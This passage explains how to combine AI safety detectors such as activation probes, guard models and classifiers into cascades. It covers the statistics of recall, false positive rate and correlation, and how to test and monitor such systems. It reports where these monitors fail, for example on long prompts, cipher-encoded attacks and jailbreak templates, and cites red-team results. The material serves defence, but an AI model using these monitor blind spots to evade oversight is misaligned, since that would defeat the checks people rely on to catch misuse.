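The first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built had two text classifiers. The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that total, so escalating less would have saved little. The obvious next step was a first stage that used less compute, such as a probe.

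A first stage can tolerate more false alarms than a detector that works alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the system escalates the inputs its first stage flags instead of refusing them, so a false alarm at that stage uses extra computing time but doesn't inconvenience the user.

### Recall when both detectors must agree

In the simplest cascade, the service acts only if both detectors flag the input. Its recall is

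P(both flag) = P(first flags) × P(second flags, given that the first did)

The order of the detectors affects the cost of running them but not this product. Positive correlation between the detectors on harmful inputs raises the second factor. In the earlier example with 1,000 harmful inputs, each detector missed 100 and they jointly missed 55, so a cascade catches the 855 that both flag. If the misses were independent, it would catch only 810, because the cascade loses every input that either detector misses and independent misses would overlap less. Correlation makes a rule that acts on either flag worse, since it misses 55 inputs instead of 10.

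The second stage can remove false alarms but cannot add detections. *SilentCall* (2026) measured this in a related task, detecting malicious actions by AI agents whose underlying models had been tampered with. A fast classifier caught every malicious action in 4 milliseconds, but with an FPR of 16.35%. Sending the actions it rated "critical" to a small language model reduced the FPR to 1.73% and raised the average time to 520 milliseconds. Using an even smaller language model instead reduced the FPR to 0.73%, but it cleared two malicious actions that the classifier had caught. Sending the "warning" actions to the larger language model as well raised its FPR from 1.73% to 4.45% without catching anything more, since the classifier had already rated every malicious action as critical.

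The cascade in this test escalated 42.9% of all actions, which is far more than a service should expect. The published rates imply that about a third of the test actions were malicious. On almost entirely benign traffic, the same classifier would escalate about 16%.

### Comparing the rules at the same false positive rate

Correlation usually affects benign inputs too, which removes its benefit to a cascade. Suppose detectors A and B each have an AUC of 0.90 in the normal model, and every rule has an overall FPR of 0.1%. The table compares independent scores with scores that have a correlation of 0.5 in both classes.

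| Rule | Benign traffic that B reads | Recall at ρ = 0 | Recall at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | None | 10% | 10% |
| Act if either flags | Nearly all | 13% | 12% |
| Act if both flag, equal thresholds | 3.2% at ρ = 0, 0.8% at ρ = 0.5 | 23% | 14% |
| A escalates 5%, then B decides alone | 5% | 23% | 13% |
| A escalates 5%, then the average decides | 5% | 28% | 16% |
| Average over all traffic | All | 30% | 16% |

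The either-flag rule does badly because the two detectors have to split the permitted false alarms. Each is limited to an FPR of about 0.05%, where it catches only 7% of harmful inputs.

When both detectors must flag an input and their scores are independent, each can have an FPR of 3.2% for an overall FPR of 0.1%. Each then catches 48% of harmful inputs, so overall recall is 48% × 48% = 23%. With the same thresholds and a correlation of 0.5, B would flag 65% of the harmful inputs A catches, and recall would rise to 32%. But false alarms would also coincide more often, and the overall FPR would rise to 0.64%. To bring it back to 0.1%, each detector's FPR has to fall to 0.8%. A then catches only 28% of harmful inputs, B flags 51% of those, and recall is 14%.

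The cascade's recall depends heavily on which class the correlation occurs in. Recall would be 32% if the scores had a correlation of 0.5 only in the harmful class, but 8%, which is worse than A alone, if they had that correlation only in the benign class.

The best cascade in the table averages A's score with B's. If the scores are independent, it catches 28% of harmful inputs, almost as many as averaging over all traffic, but runs B on only a twentieth of that traffic. At a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the two methods is negligible, because an input with a very high average almost always has a high score from A. Correlation reduces both the loss from screening by A and the benefit of adding B.

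These small losses depend on the two detectors being equally good. At an FPR of 5%, A catches 57% of harmful inputs, so the cascade can't catch more than 57% even if B is perfect. The better the second detector is compared with the first, the more traffic the first should escalate. In their cascade of text classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal testing. That protects against known attacks, but a new kind of misuse that the first detector misses would still pass, even if the second detector would have flagged it.

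### What changes among escalated inputs

Because the cascade selects inputs by A's score, that score varies less among the inputs that B sees. In the example where A escalates 5% of benign traffic, the standard deviation of A's score among benign inputs falls from 1 to 0.37. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it lowers the correlation between the detectors. If k is the standard deviation after selection divided by the one before, the new correlation in the normal model is

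ρ′ = kρ / √(1 − ρ² + k²ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 on all traffic drops to 0.21 among escalated benign inputs and 0.34 among escalated harmful ones. A team that measured correlation only on escalated inputs would think its detectors were much more independent than they are.

A also appears to be a worse detector than it is. The gap between its average scores on harmful and benign inputs shrinks from 1.81 to 0.44, since escalation has already removed most of the benign inputs with low scores. B's gap shrinks only to 1.13. But the likelihood ratio hardly changes:

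p₁(s | escalated) / p₀(s | escalated) = L(s) × P₀(escalated) / P₁(escalated)

The last factor is the same for every escalated input, so it doesn't affect their order. In the example, equal weights are the best rule both on all traffic and after escalation. If the team put the gaps and benign correlations of the escalated inputs into the normal model's weight formula, A would get more than twice B's weight. The formula no longer applies because selection has made the scores non-normal.

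Logistic regression is safer here because it estimates the ratio directly. The team should fit it, or at least check it, on escalated inputs, because weights fitted on all traffic depend heavily on easy inputs that the second detector will never receive.

False positive rates don't carry over either. If B has an FPR of 1% on all benign traffic, its FPR among the escalated benign inputs is about 7% at a correlation of 0.5. The problem may be larger when the first stage selects by topic. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system whose first tier is a fast classifier that checks whether content is related to biology. All the benign inputs that reach its second tier should therefore be about biology. If the second tier's threshold were set on general chat, the FPR measured there would be a poor guide to how many of these inputs it flags.

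To rank all traffic in one list, the service can score escalated inputs by L(a, b) and the rest by A's own ratio, L_A(a). This is the best order the available scores allow. The logs contain B's scores only for inputs that A escalated, so to estimate the correlation on all traffic, the service has to send B a random sample of the others. This sample also reveals some of the harmful inputs that A misses.

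### The production system of Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues built their final system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has three steps.

1. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model is writing.
2. If the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange.
3. The system combines the two logits and decides whether to refuse:

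z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The nearly equal weights are consistent with their experiment on pairs of detectors. The system keeps the first score after escalation, as does the best cascade in the table above.

They first tested this design on their collection of about 7,000 attack exchanges. The cascade let fewer attacks succeed than running the classifier alone on every exchange, and it used about a hundredth of the compute. Since the classifier accounts for nearly all the compute, it must have run on only about 1% of the traffic at that setting.

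The production setting is more cautious. In December 2025, the company ran the system on real traffic as a shadow deployment, in which its verdicts didn't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of escalated exchanges. The table compares this system with its predecessors.

| System | Compute (first row = 100) | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
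|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer base model and a more efficient pipeline reduced the second-stage classifier's compute by a factor of about three, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 14. According to Anthropic, the system would add roughly 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4, whereas the first generation of these classifiers added 23.7%.

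The refusal rate is far below the first generation's 0.38% but slightly above the rates of the previous two systems. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so the refusal rate isn't exactly a false positive rate.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break the production system. After 30 hours of work, they found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions about weapons. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would have worked on all eight.

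Finding one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weak evidence that it is harder to break than the previous cascade. At the previous cascade's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced 1.7 on average, so finding one is not surprising.

The result also gives almost no information about correlation, because it records only whether an attack got past the whole system. Two strong detectors that miss the same attacks could produce the same result as two weaker detectors that miss different ones. There was only one serious breach, so there is no pattern of failures to analyse. To measure dependence, the company would have to run the classifier on the attacks that the probe did not escalate and then compare the two detectors' misses.

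### Google DeepMind's cascade for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues pair a probe with a language model in a different way. Their cascade detects requests for help with cyberattacks and has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is τ₁ or lower, the input passes.
- If the score is τ₂ or higher, the system flags the input.
- If the score is in between, a prompted language model decides.

In Anthropic's cascade, the classifier reads every exchange that the probe flags. Here, the language model reads only exchanges whose probe scores fall in an uncertain middle band, so it is called less often but can't correct false alarms with very high probe scores. Correlation between the two detectors' errors matters only within the middle band, because the language model reads nothing else.

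On the weighted error described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone scored 2.04% and the selected probe scored 2.64%. Running the probe first and sending about 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower error than either alone. The cascade could already match Flash's error at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, because the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

Past a certain point, sending more inputs to the language model increased the error. This would happen if the probe were right on some inputs where the language model is wrong, so it suggests that their errors differ. The evidence is weak because the error bars of most settings overlap and Kramár and colleagues chose the best setting using the test results. They are not very worried about the second problem because they varied only one parameter.

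The middle band's position matters as well as its width. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested a cascade that escalates inputs whose score is within a margin of the first classifier's threshold. A wider margin takes more computation and should miss less, but on four of five data sets, widening it from 0.05 to 0.15 changed the F1 score by no more than a few thousandths. On the fifth, which contained toxic text, the classifier's threshold was 0.15, so the wider margin extended down to a score of zero, where most benign inputs presumably lie. The cascade escalated most of the data, and the average time per input rose from 59 to 75 milliseconds.

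### More recent systems

Anthropic now uses the same two-stage design against cyber misuse. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June, describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates some of it to a language-model classifier, which then decides "in combination with the initial probe's verdict". The company weighted the classifier's training data toward long tasks by AI agents, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse.

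On most interfaces, a flagged request now goes to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused outright. False alarms therefore disrupt users less, so the service can tolerate more of them. In a post on these safeguards, Anthropic says it deliberately blocks many benign requests close to the boundary, and that this "safety margin" is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In a cascade, the margin has to be wide at both stages, because lowering only the second threshold can't recover misuse that the probe never escalated.

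Anthropic ran a software exploitation benchmark with the safeguards switched on, and the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The benchmark's tasks are openly offensive, so it tests coverage more than resistance to jailbreaks. The result also shows that a detector's recall on long tasks depends on when recall is measured, because a system can flag nearly every attempt but allow a good deal of work first.

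Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the company has kept a wide margin while reducing false positives below their level at Fable 5's launch. None of these descriptions gives the correlation between the probe and the classifier.

### When the assembled system differs from its parts

The calculations so far assume that each detector gives an input the same score whether it runs alone or with others. This is true of detectors that only read, but not of safeguards that change what the model receives or writes. Alotaibi and Ahmed found large differences when they combined the safeguards they had first tested separately.

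Their assembled system ran the input filters first, then the safeguards that change the model's answer, then the output check, and an attack had to get past all of them. They predicted an attack's success rate by counting the behaviours on which the separate attacks had beaten every safeguard, then attacked the assembled system directly. The results for Vicuna were as follows.

| | Predicted from separate tests | Measured | Best safeguard alone |
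|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, six safeguards without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Attack success, all seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Benign prompts refused, six safeguards | 56% | 82% | |
| Benign prompts refused, all seven | 60% | 83% | |

With the guard model included, attacks succeeded too rarely for a useful comparison. Without it, the measured success rate was ten percentage points higher than predicted, and it exceeded the prediction in all three repetitions. The six safeguards together worked better than the best one alone, which allowed 65% of attacks, but the improvement was less than half of what the separate tests suggested. On Llama-2, the same six were predicted to allow 1.3% of attacks but allowed 6.3%, no better than the best single safeguard.

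Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance is a simpler explanation and probably accounts for much of it. Each separate test was a random search that could fail by bad luck. The prediction counts a behaviour as protected if any of the six searches failed, so one unlucky search is enough.

The filters for improbable text and unusual tokens are a clear example, since they blocked almost nothing on the shared prompts. Attacks on the pair succeeded 72% of the time, close to the 74% for the undefended model. The predicted success rate was lower, at 65%, because the two separate searches did not always succeed on the same behaviours.

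The error grows with the number of searches. Given how repeatable the attack is and how much the behaviours vary in difficulty, six separate searches against the undefended model would all succeed on only about half of the behaviours. The same method would therefore predict that six safeguards that do nothing provide substantial protection.

False refusals need to be considered separately because the benign tests involved no search. The assembled system refused every benign prompt that at least one safeguard had refused when run alone, and another 23 in 100 that none had. On 400 prompts from a second benign collection, the predicted refusal rate was 90%, but the assembled system refused 398 (99.5%).

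The extra refusals come from the two safeguards that change the model's answer. When both run, the model responds to the altered copies of the prompt under the system prompt that encourages refusal. It can then refuse most copies of a benign prompt that it would have answered with either safeguard alone.

Testing the detectors separately made the assembled system look safer and less obstructive than it was. If the detectors only read and score inputs, a service can avoid both errors without building the whole cascade by running every detector on the same fixed inputs and applying the cascade's thresholds to the saved scores. This gives the exact result for those inputs, but not for the inputs an attacker would choose after encountering the assembled system.

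## Testing the combined score before and after deployment

The false positive rate and recall of a combined score don't follow from those of its parts, so the score needs its own test. A service can run this test in five steps.

1. Divide the labelled inputs into three parts: one for fitting the combining rule, one for setting the threshold and one for the final measurement. Keep all versions of the same attack in one part.
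2. Set the combined threshold on benign traffic like the service's own, at the FPR the service can afford.
3. Freeze the rule and the threshold, then measure FPR, recall and AUC on the third part.
4. Refit the rule without one family of attacks, measure recall on that family, and repeat for every other family.
5. Compare the combined score with the best single detector on the same inputs at the same FPR.

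### Setting the threshold

In the normal model, a detector has an FPR of 0.1% at a threshold of 3.09. That threshold is too high for the average of two detectors, because the average varies less than either score. If two detectors with an AUC of 0.90 are independent, their average exceeds 3.09 on only about 6 benign inputs in a million. Recall is then 3.5%, compared with 30% at an FPR of 0.1%. The same threshold is too low for a rule that flags an input when either detector does, because the rule's FPR can reach 0.2%.

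The choice of benign inputs can matter even more. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) fitted a probe on each of five open models, using general collections of harmful and harmless requests, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. At those thresholds, each probe flagged at most 3 of the 250 benign prompts in XSTest, even though these prompts resemble harmful ones. Schwarz then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests, each with one request for harmful help and one for legitimate work on the same topic. Each probe flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 legitimate requests (68.6% to 98.6%).

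Their AUC was at least 0.996 on the general requests and between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs. Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. But the legitimate request in one pair often scored higher than the harmful request in another, so no single threshold worked well. Even thresholds chosen on other pairs from the same set gave an average error rate of 23% to 33% across the two classes.

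Ordinary traffic contains far fewer such close calls, so these figures don't estimate any service's false positive rate. But a service whose customers include many security researchers should include their requests when it sets the threshold. It should also fit the rule on such requests, because probes that Schwarz trained directly on matched pairs reached an AUC of at least 0.98 on held-out pairs for the three models tested.

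A threshold can also be too strict for new traffic. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) set a threshold on a general benign collection and applied it to a separate set of jailbreaks, where it caught 3%. A threshold suited to the new data would have caught 25%.

### Detectors as hypothesis tests

A detector's decision has the form of a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the input is benign, so a false alarm is a Type I error, the rejection of a true null hypothesis. A statistician fixes the Type I error rate in advance, but detectors usually come with a default threshold and no guaranteed false alarm rate.

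In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi tested the default thresholds of five widely used classifiers, including Granite Guardian, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation filter, on paraphrases of 150 benign prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard. The default thresholds flagged between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases, depending on the classifier.

The audit also compared each prompt's score with the scores of its paraphrases. For m paraphrases, the usual p-value in a test of this kind is

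p = (1 + number of paraphrases that score at least as high) / (m + 1)

If rewording a benign prompt does not systematically change its score, the prompt is equally likely to have any rank among its paraphrases. The chance that p is 0.1 or less is then at most 10%, for any detector and any number of paraphrases. All five classifiers clearly departed from this pattern.

Punjabi then gave each prompt its own threshold, based on paraphrases. This reduced the false positive rate on benign content to between 11% and 23%, but detection of harmful requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five classifiers ended at 10–14%, so they flagged harmful requests about as often as benign ones. Part of this loss may come from the method, because a harmful request won't stand out from its paraphrases if they score as high as it does.

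The method is also impractical at low false positive rates (FPRs). With m paraphrases per prompt, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so an FPR of 0.1% would require 999 paraphrases of every prompt. Ordinary benign traffic can replace the paraphrases. If a service scores n benign inputs and sets its threshold at the k-th highest score, a new benign input from the same source exceeds the threshold with probability k/(n + 1). With 9,999 inputs and k = 10, that is 0.1%. This holds for a combined score no matter how strongly the detectors depend on each other.

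### How many benign inputs a test needs

That 0.1% is an average over all the samples the service might have drawn. With about 10,000 benign inputs, the true FPR of the resulting threshold will be between 0.05% and 0.17% in 95% of samples. For two independent detectors with an AUC of 0.90, recall rises from 23% to 36% across that range, so the sample alone can change recall by 13 points.

Measuring the FPR on a fresh sample has the same difficulty. The table gives the 95% interval when the observed rate is exactly 0.1%.

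| Benign inputs | False positives | 95% interval for the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.094% to 0.106% |

A test with no false positives can be just as uninformative. Three of Schwarz's five probes flagged none of the 250 XSTest prompts, but the interval for each probe's false positive rate extends to 1.5%, fifteen times a target of 0.1%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 benign inputs with no false positives.

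Labeling a million inputs by hand is impractical, so a service will usually treat a random sample of its traffic as benign. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is harmful and the rule has a recall of 80% at an FPR of 0.1%. In a million inputs, it flags about 80 harmful ones along with 1,000 false positives, so the measured FPR is 8% higher than the true FPR. At a target FPR of 0.01% and the same recall, there would be only 100 false positives, and the measured FPR would be 80% too high. Reading the flagged inputs and removing the harmful ones from the count corrects this.

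### Holding out whole families of attacks

A random split puts versions of the same attack in both the training data and the test data, so it measures how well the combining rule recognises attacks it has already seen. A detector's performance on one family of attacks can be a very poor guide to its performance on another. At the same threshold, Alotaibi and Ahmed's improbable-text filter blocked every prompt from one published attack and none from their main search. With Vicuna as the protected model, their middle-layer probe blocked 89% of unmodified harmful requests, 22% of the prompts from the published attack and none from the main search. A rule fitted only on the published attack would probably give the filter a large weight.

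*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers by holding out one data set at a time from a collection of 18, with 105,000 samples in total. Six of the data sets contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a classifier could do well on random splits by recognising which data set a prompt came from. Luo and colleagues cite the paper as finding that ordinary splits overstate AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The paper also treats two of the data sets as one because they use identical system prompts, so training on one and testing on the other would not have been a real test on new data.

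Fixing the threshold first, on the service's own benign traffic, also makes it possible to measure recall on a held-out family that contains only attacks, where AUC is undefined.

The benign inputs should also vary in the same ways as the attacks. Luo and colleagues encoded harmful prompts in three simple ciphers and left the benign ones in plain text, and their score separated the two with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.89. A character statistic that used no language model reached at least 0.997. When they encoded both classes, the AUC of their score fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, so the score had been detecting the encoding rather than the harm. The much better result for probes described earlier came from models fine-tuned to use ciphers.

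Near-duplicate attacks also make confidence intervals too narrow. If a test set contains groups of m similar attacks, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the variance of the measured recall increases by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

This is the same calculation that gives the effective number of detectors. Suppose a team has 500 attacks, made by rewording 50 originals ten times each, and r is 0.8. The design effect is 8.2, so the test gives about as much information as 61 independent attacks. With a recall of 60%, the interval is plus or minus 12 percentage points, whereas treating the attacks as independent would give plus or minus 4.

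Luo and colleagues had this problem with 23 sets of results that drew on the same 200 requests. They estimated a design effect of 9.3, which made the 23 sets equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones, so they didn't count how many sets agreed with their conclusion. Resampling whole groups of related attacks when computing the interval remedies this problem.

### Comparing with the best single detector

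The natural baseline for the combination is the best single detector, because the combination has to improve on it by enough to justify running the extra detectors. The team should pick that detector on the tuning data. Picking it on the test data favours whichever detector happened to score well there, just as tuning the combination's weights on the test data favours the combination.

Testers should compute both scores on the same inputs so that differences between inputs cancel out. For example, the 95% intervals for two of Alotaibi and Ahmed's breach rates overlap slightly (69–79% with no safeguard and 59–70% with the one that alters copies of the prompt). But when they matched the attempts, 43 succeeded only without the safeguard and 15 only with it. McNemar's test, which uses only these disagreements, gives a p-value of 0.0003. The true p-value is probably somewhat larger, since the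 300 attempts covered only 100 behaviours.

For recall at a fixed FPR, a paired bootstrap also accounts for uncertainty in the thresholds.

1. Draw groups of related attacks at random with replacement, and do the same for benign inputs. Use the same draw for both scores.
2. Reset each score's threshold to the target FPR on the benign inputs in the draw.
3. Compute both recalls and subtract one from the other.
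4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Leaving out the second step makes the interval too narrow. Schwarz acknowledges that the intervals for the refitted thresholds have this limitation.

DeLong's test, which Luo and colleagues use, compares two AUCs without resampling. For each harmful input, find the share of benign inputs it outranks under the combined score, and subtract the share it outranks under the single detector. For each benign input, do the same with the share of harmful inputs that outrank it. The variance of the difference between the AUCs is then

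v₁/n₁ + v₀/n₀

where v₁ and v₀ are the variances of these differences among the n₁ harmful and n₀ benign inputs. A difference of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be chance. The basic test assumes independent inputs, so near-duplicates make it overconfident. It also can't show whether the gain occurs at the FPR the service uses.

### Errors in the grader

Gao (2026) points out in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that almost every paper on jailbreaks relies on an automated judge for its success rates. Luo and colleagues tried three such judges and excluded one from their statistical tests because it marked about 30% of word-for-word refusals as successful attacks.

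The grader's random errors mostly add noise, but errors it shares with a detector make that detector look better than it is. In the earlier example, a related grader labelled 50 of a guard model's 100 misses as benign, so the guard model's miss rate appeared to be 5.3% instead of 10%. A probe that also misses 10% of harmful inputs, independently of the guard model, would still appear to miss 10%, almost twice the guard model's apparent rate. A rule fitted to these labels would therefore give the guard model too much weight.

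Mislabelled inputs also distort the threshold. The probe correctly flags 45 of the 50 inputs mislabelled as benign, but they count as false positives in the test. An FPR of 0.1% allows only ten false positives in a set of 10,000 benign inputs, so the team would have to raise the probe's threshold drastically. People should therefore check the labels of the highest-scoring "benign" inputs first.

### New traffic can change the dependence

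A test measures the dependence between detectors on one mix of inputs, and that dependence can change with a new mix even if the detectors stay the same. Kramár and colleagues tested their detectors of cyberattack requests on very long prompts, which they made by adding large amounts of code to short ones. They had trained the probes in this table only on shorter prompts.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
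|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |

The first three detectors all fail on long attacks, although one of them is a separate language model that reads text. Suppose a service combines the attention probe with Flash Lite, and their misses are independent among short attacks and among long ones. If all attacks are short, 1.1% of them get past both detectors. If one attack in ten is long, 5.9% get past both, and the correlation φ between the misses rises from 0 to 0.22. The last probe would instead flag most ordinary long prompts.

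Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe on long prompts, and it missed only 1.3% of the long attacks. A team can therefore avoid this weakness, but it has to know about the shift to train for it.

New attacks can also change which detector is best. For example, the breach rate of Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model rose from 3% under one kind of attack to 19% under a second. Of the 64 attempts that got past it under either attack, 55 succeeded only under the second. The second attack was more effective against the guard model even though it succeeded only 22% of the time against the undefended model, compared with 74% for the first. A combining rule fitted on the first attack would depend almost entirely on the guard model. More generally, attackers who target a whole pipeline can produce joint failures that fixed test sets do not show.

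### Reversed rankings

A detector can rank harmful inputs above benign ones and still score successful attacks lower than failed ones. Luo and colleagues put 100 harmful requests into jailbreak templates and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B, which produced harmful answers to 27. They scored the same prompts with a classifier that uses the model's attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens. The score separated the harmful prompts from benign ones in the same templates with an AUC of 0.803. But among the harmful prompts, a successful attack outscored a failed one only 22% of the time.

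At a threshold meant to give an FPR of 5%, the score flagged 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. Raising the target to 10% increased these counts to 59 and 8. The score was still better than random blocking, but most of the attacks it flagged would have failed anyway.

Recall could therefore fall after deployment even if the detector doesn't change. It was 35% over all 100 attacks, but if attackers abandon the templates that fail and keep those that work, it drops towards 15%. Reversing the sign of the score's weight in the combination wouldn't help, because benign inputs tend to score even lower.

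Four other internal scores on the same model also ranked successful attacks below failed ones, with AUCs between 0.145 and 0.248, so combining them would do little to detect the successful attacks, which matter most. Llama Guard, which reads the text, was close to chance at 0.507. This somewhat supports adding a different kind of detector, although Llama Guard also supplied the labels. On Llama-3.1-8B, the result was the same with a second judge, which counted only 14 of the 27 attacks as successful. Across three protected models, six of nine AUCs were clearly below 0.5 and none was clearly above it.

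The model's activations did contain the missing information. Luo and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict whether an attack had succeeded. Its AUC was 0.930 on new requests and 0.875 when the template family was also new. A service could add such a classifier to its set of detectors, but would have to retrain it for each model it protects.

Full reversals, with harmful inputs ranked below benign ones, are rarer. When Luo and colleagues translated the harmful and benign inputs into Japanese, the AUC of their score fell from 0.985 to 0.228. They attribute this partly to a translation artefact that made the prompts unusually similar. Even so, a service that expands into a new language should test the ranking in that language before it relies on the old weights.

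### Missing scores

Detectors may fail to return a score more often on harmful inputs than on benign ones. The closest evidence comes from the 240 answers that Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader refused to judge. Their main attack produced 197 of these, and the second grader judged 152 of the 197 to be breaches. Treating a missing score as a sign that an input is benign would therefore be a mistake.

A service can treat "no score" as another possible detector output and estimate its likelihood ratio. If a detector returns no score for 3% of harmful inputs and 0.3% of benign ones, that output has a likelihood ratio of 10 and should raise the input's rank.

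The threshold has to change as well. For two independent detectors, the average has an FPR of 0.1% at a threshold of 2.19. If one detector stops and the service compares the other's score with the same threshold, the FPR rises to 1.4%. If the service instead replaces the missing score with the benign mean of zero, the remaining detector would have to score about 4.37 to trigger a flag, so the system would flag almost nothing. It is safer to prepare a separate rule and threshold for each detector that might fail.

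### What to monitor

For every input, the service should log:

- each detector's raw score, or the reason it is missing
- the combined score and threshold, with the versions of the rule, the detectors and the protected model
- the input's length, language and source
- whether the protected model refused, and the verdict of any human review.

Monitoring each detector separately can miss changes in dependence. Suppose two equally good detectors have a correlation of 0.2 on benign traffic, and the service has set the threshold on their average for an FPR of 0.1%. If the correlation rises to 0.3, the FPR of the average rises to 0.15%, and at 0.5 it reaches 0.29%, even though each detector's own FPR stays the same. The service should recompute the benign correlations on a random sample every week or so. A sample of 10,000 inputs is enough to detect a change in correlation of a few hundredths.

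Confirmed misuse is a poor basis for estimating the detectors' correlation on harmful inputs because reviewers mostly see inputs with high combined scores. An input that gets a low score from one detector is flagged only if the other's score is very high. In the normal model, two detectors that each have an AUC of 0.90 and have a correlation of 0.5 among all harmful inputs have a correlation of about −0.25 among the harmful inputs flagged at an FPR of 0.1%. It is better to regularly run a fixed set of attacks, together with new ones from testers, through every detector. Correlations and joint misses can then be computed for each attack family and, as before, for the attacks that the protected model answered.

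The total number of flags will reveal only large campaigns. At an FPR of 0.1%, a million benign inputs produce about 1,000 false positives, give or take 60, so ten extra flags from a new attack would go unnoticed. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes testing whether a whole batch of prompts differs from benign traffic. This might reveal patterns that individual scores miss, but benign traffic heavily dilutes the attacks in a batch too.

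When performance drops, the service should check the threshold first, because this check needs only benign data and the threshold often fails before the ranking does. Luo and colleagues found that on several kinds of changed input, where AUC was still between 0.76 and 0.86, calibrating the score on the original data brought F1 to within 0.02 of what the best threshold could achieve. But the calibration made the probabilities worse on one set of inputs that the score already ranked well, so the service should retest after each adjustment. The cut-offs in this table are rules of thumb.

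| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The combined flag rate leaves its normal range | Read a sample of the flags, then reset the threshold if most are false |
| A benign correlation moves by more than 0.1 | Reset the threshold and refit the weights |
| Recall falls on one new family of attacks | Refit with that family in the training data, and test on others |
| Joint misses rise in several families | Look for a detector that reads a different signal |
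| The protected model changes | Retest every probe, and retrain those that have become worse |
| A detector often returns no score | Switch to the rule fitted without it |
| A detector ranks recent attacks below benign inputs, or recall on new data is higher without it | Remove the detector and refit the remaining weights |
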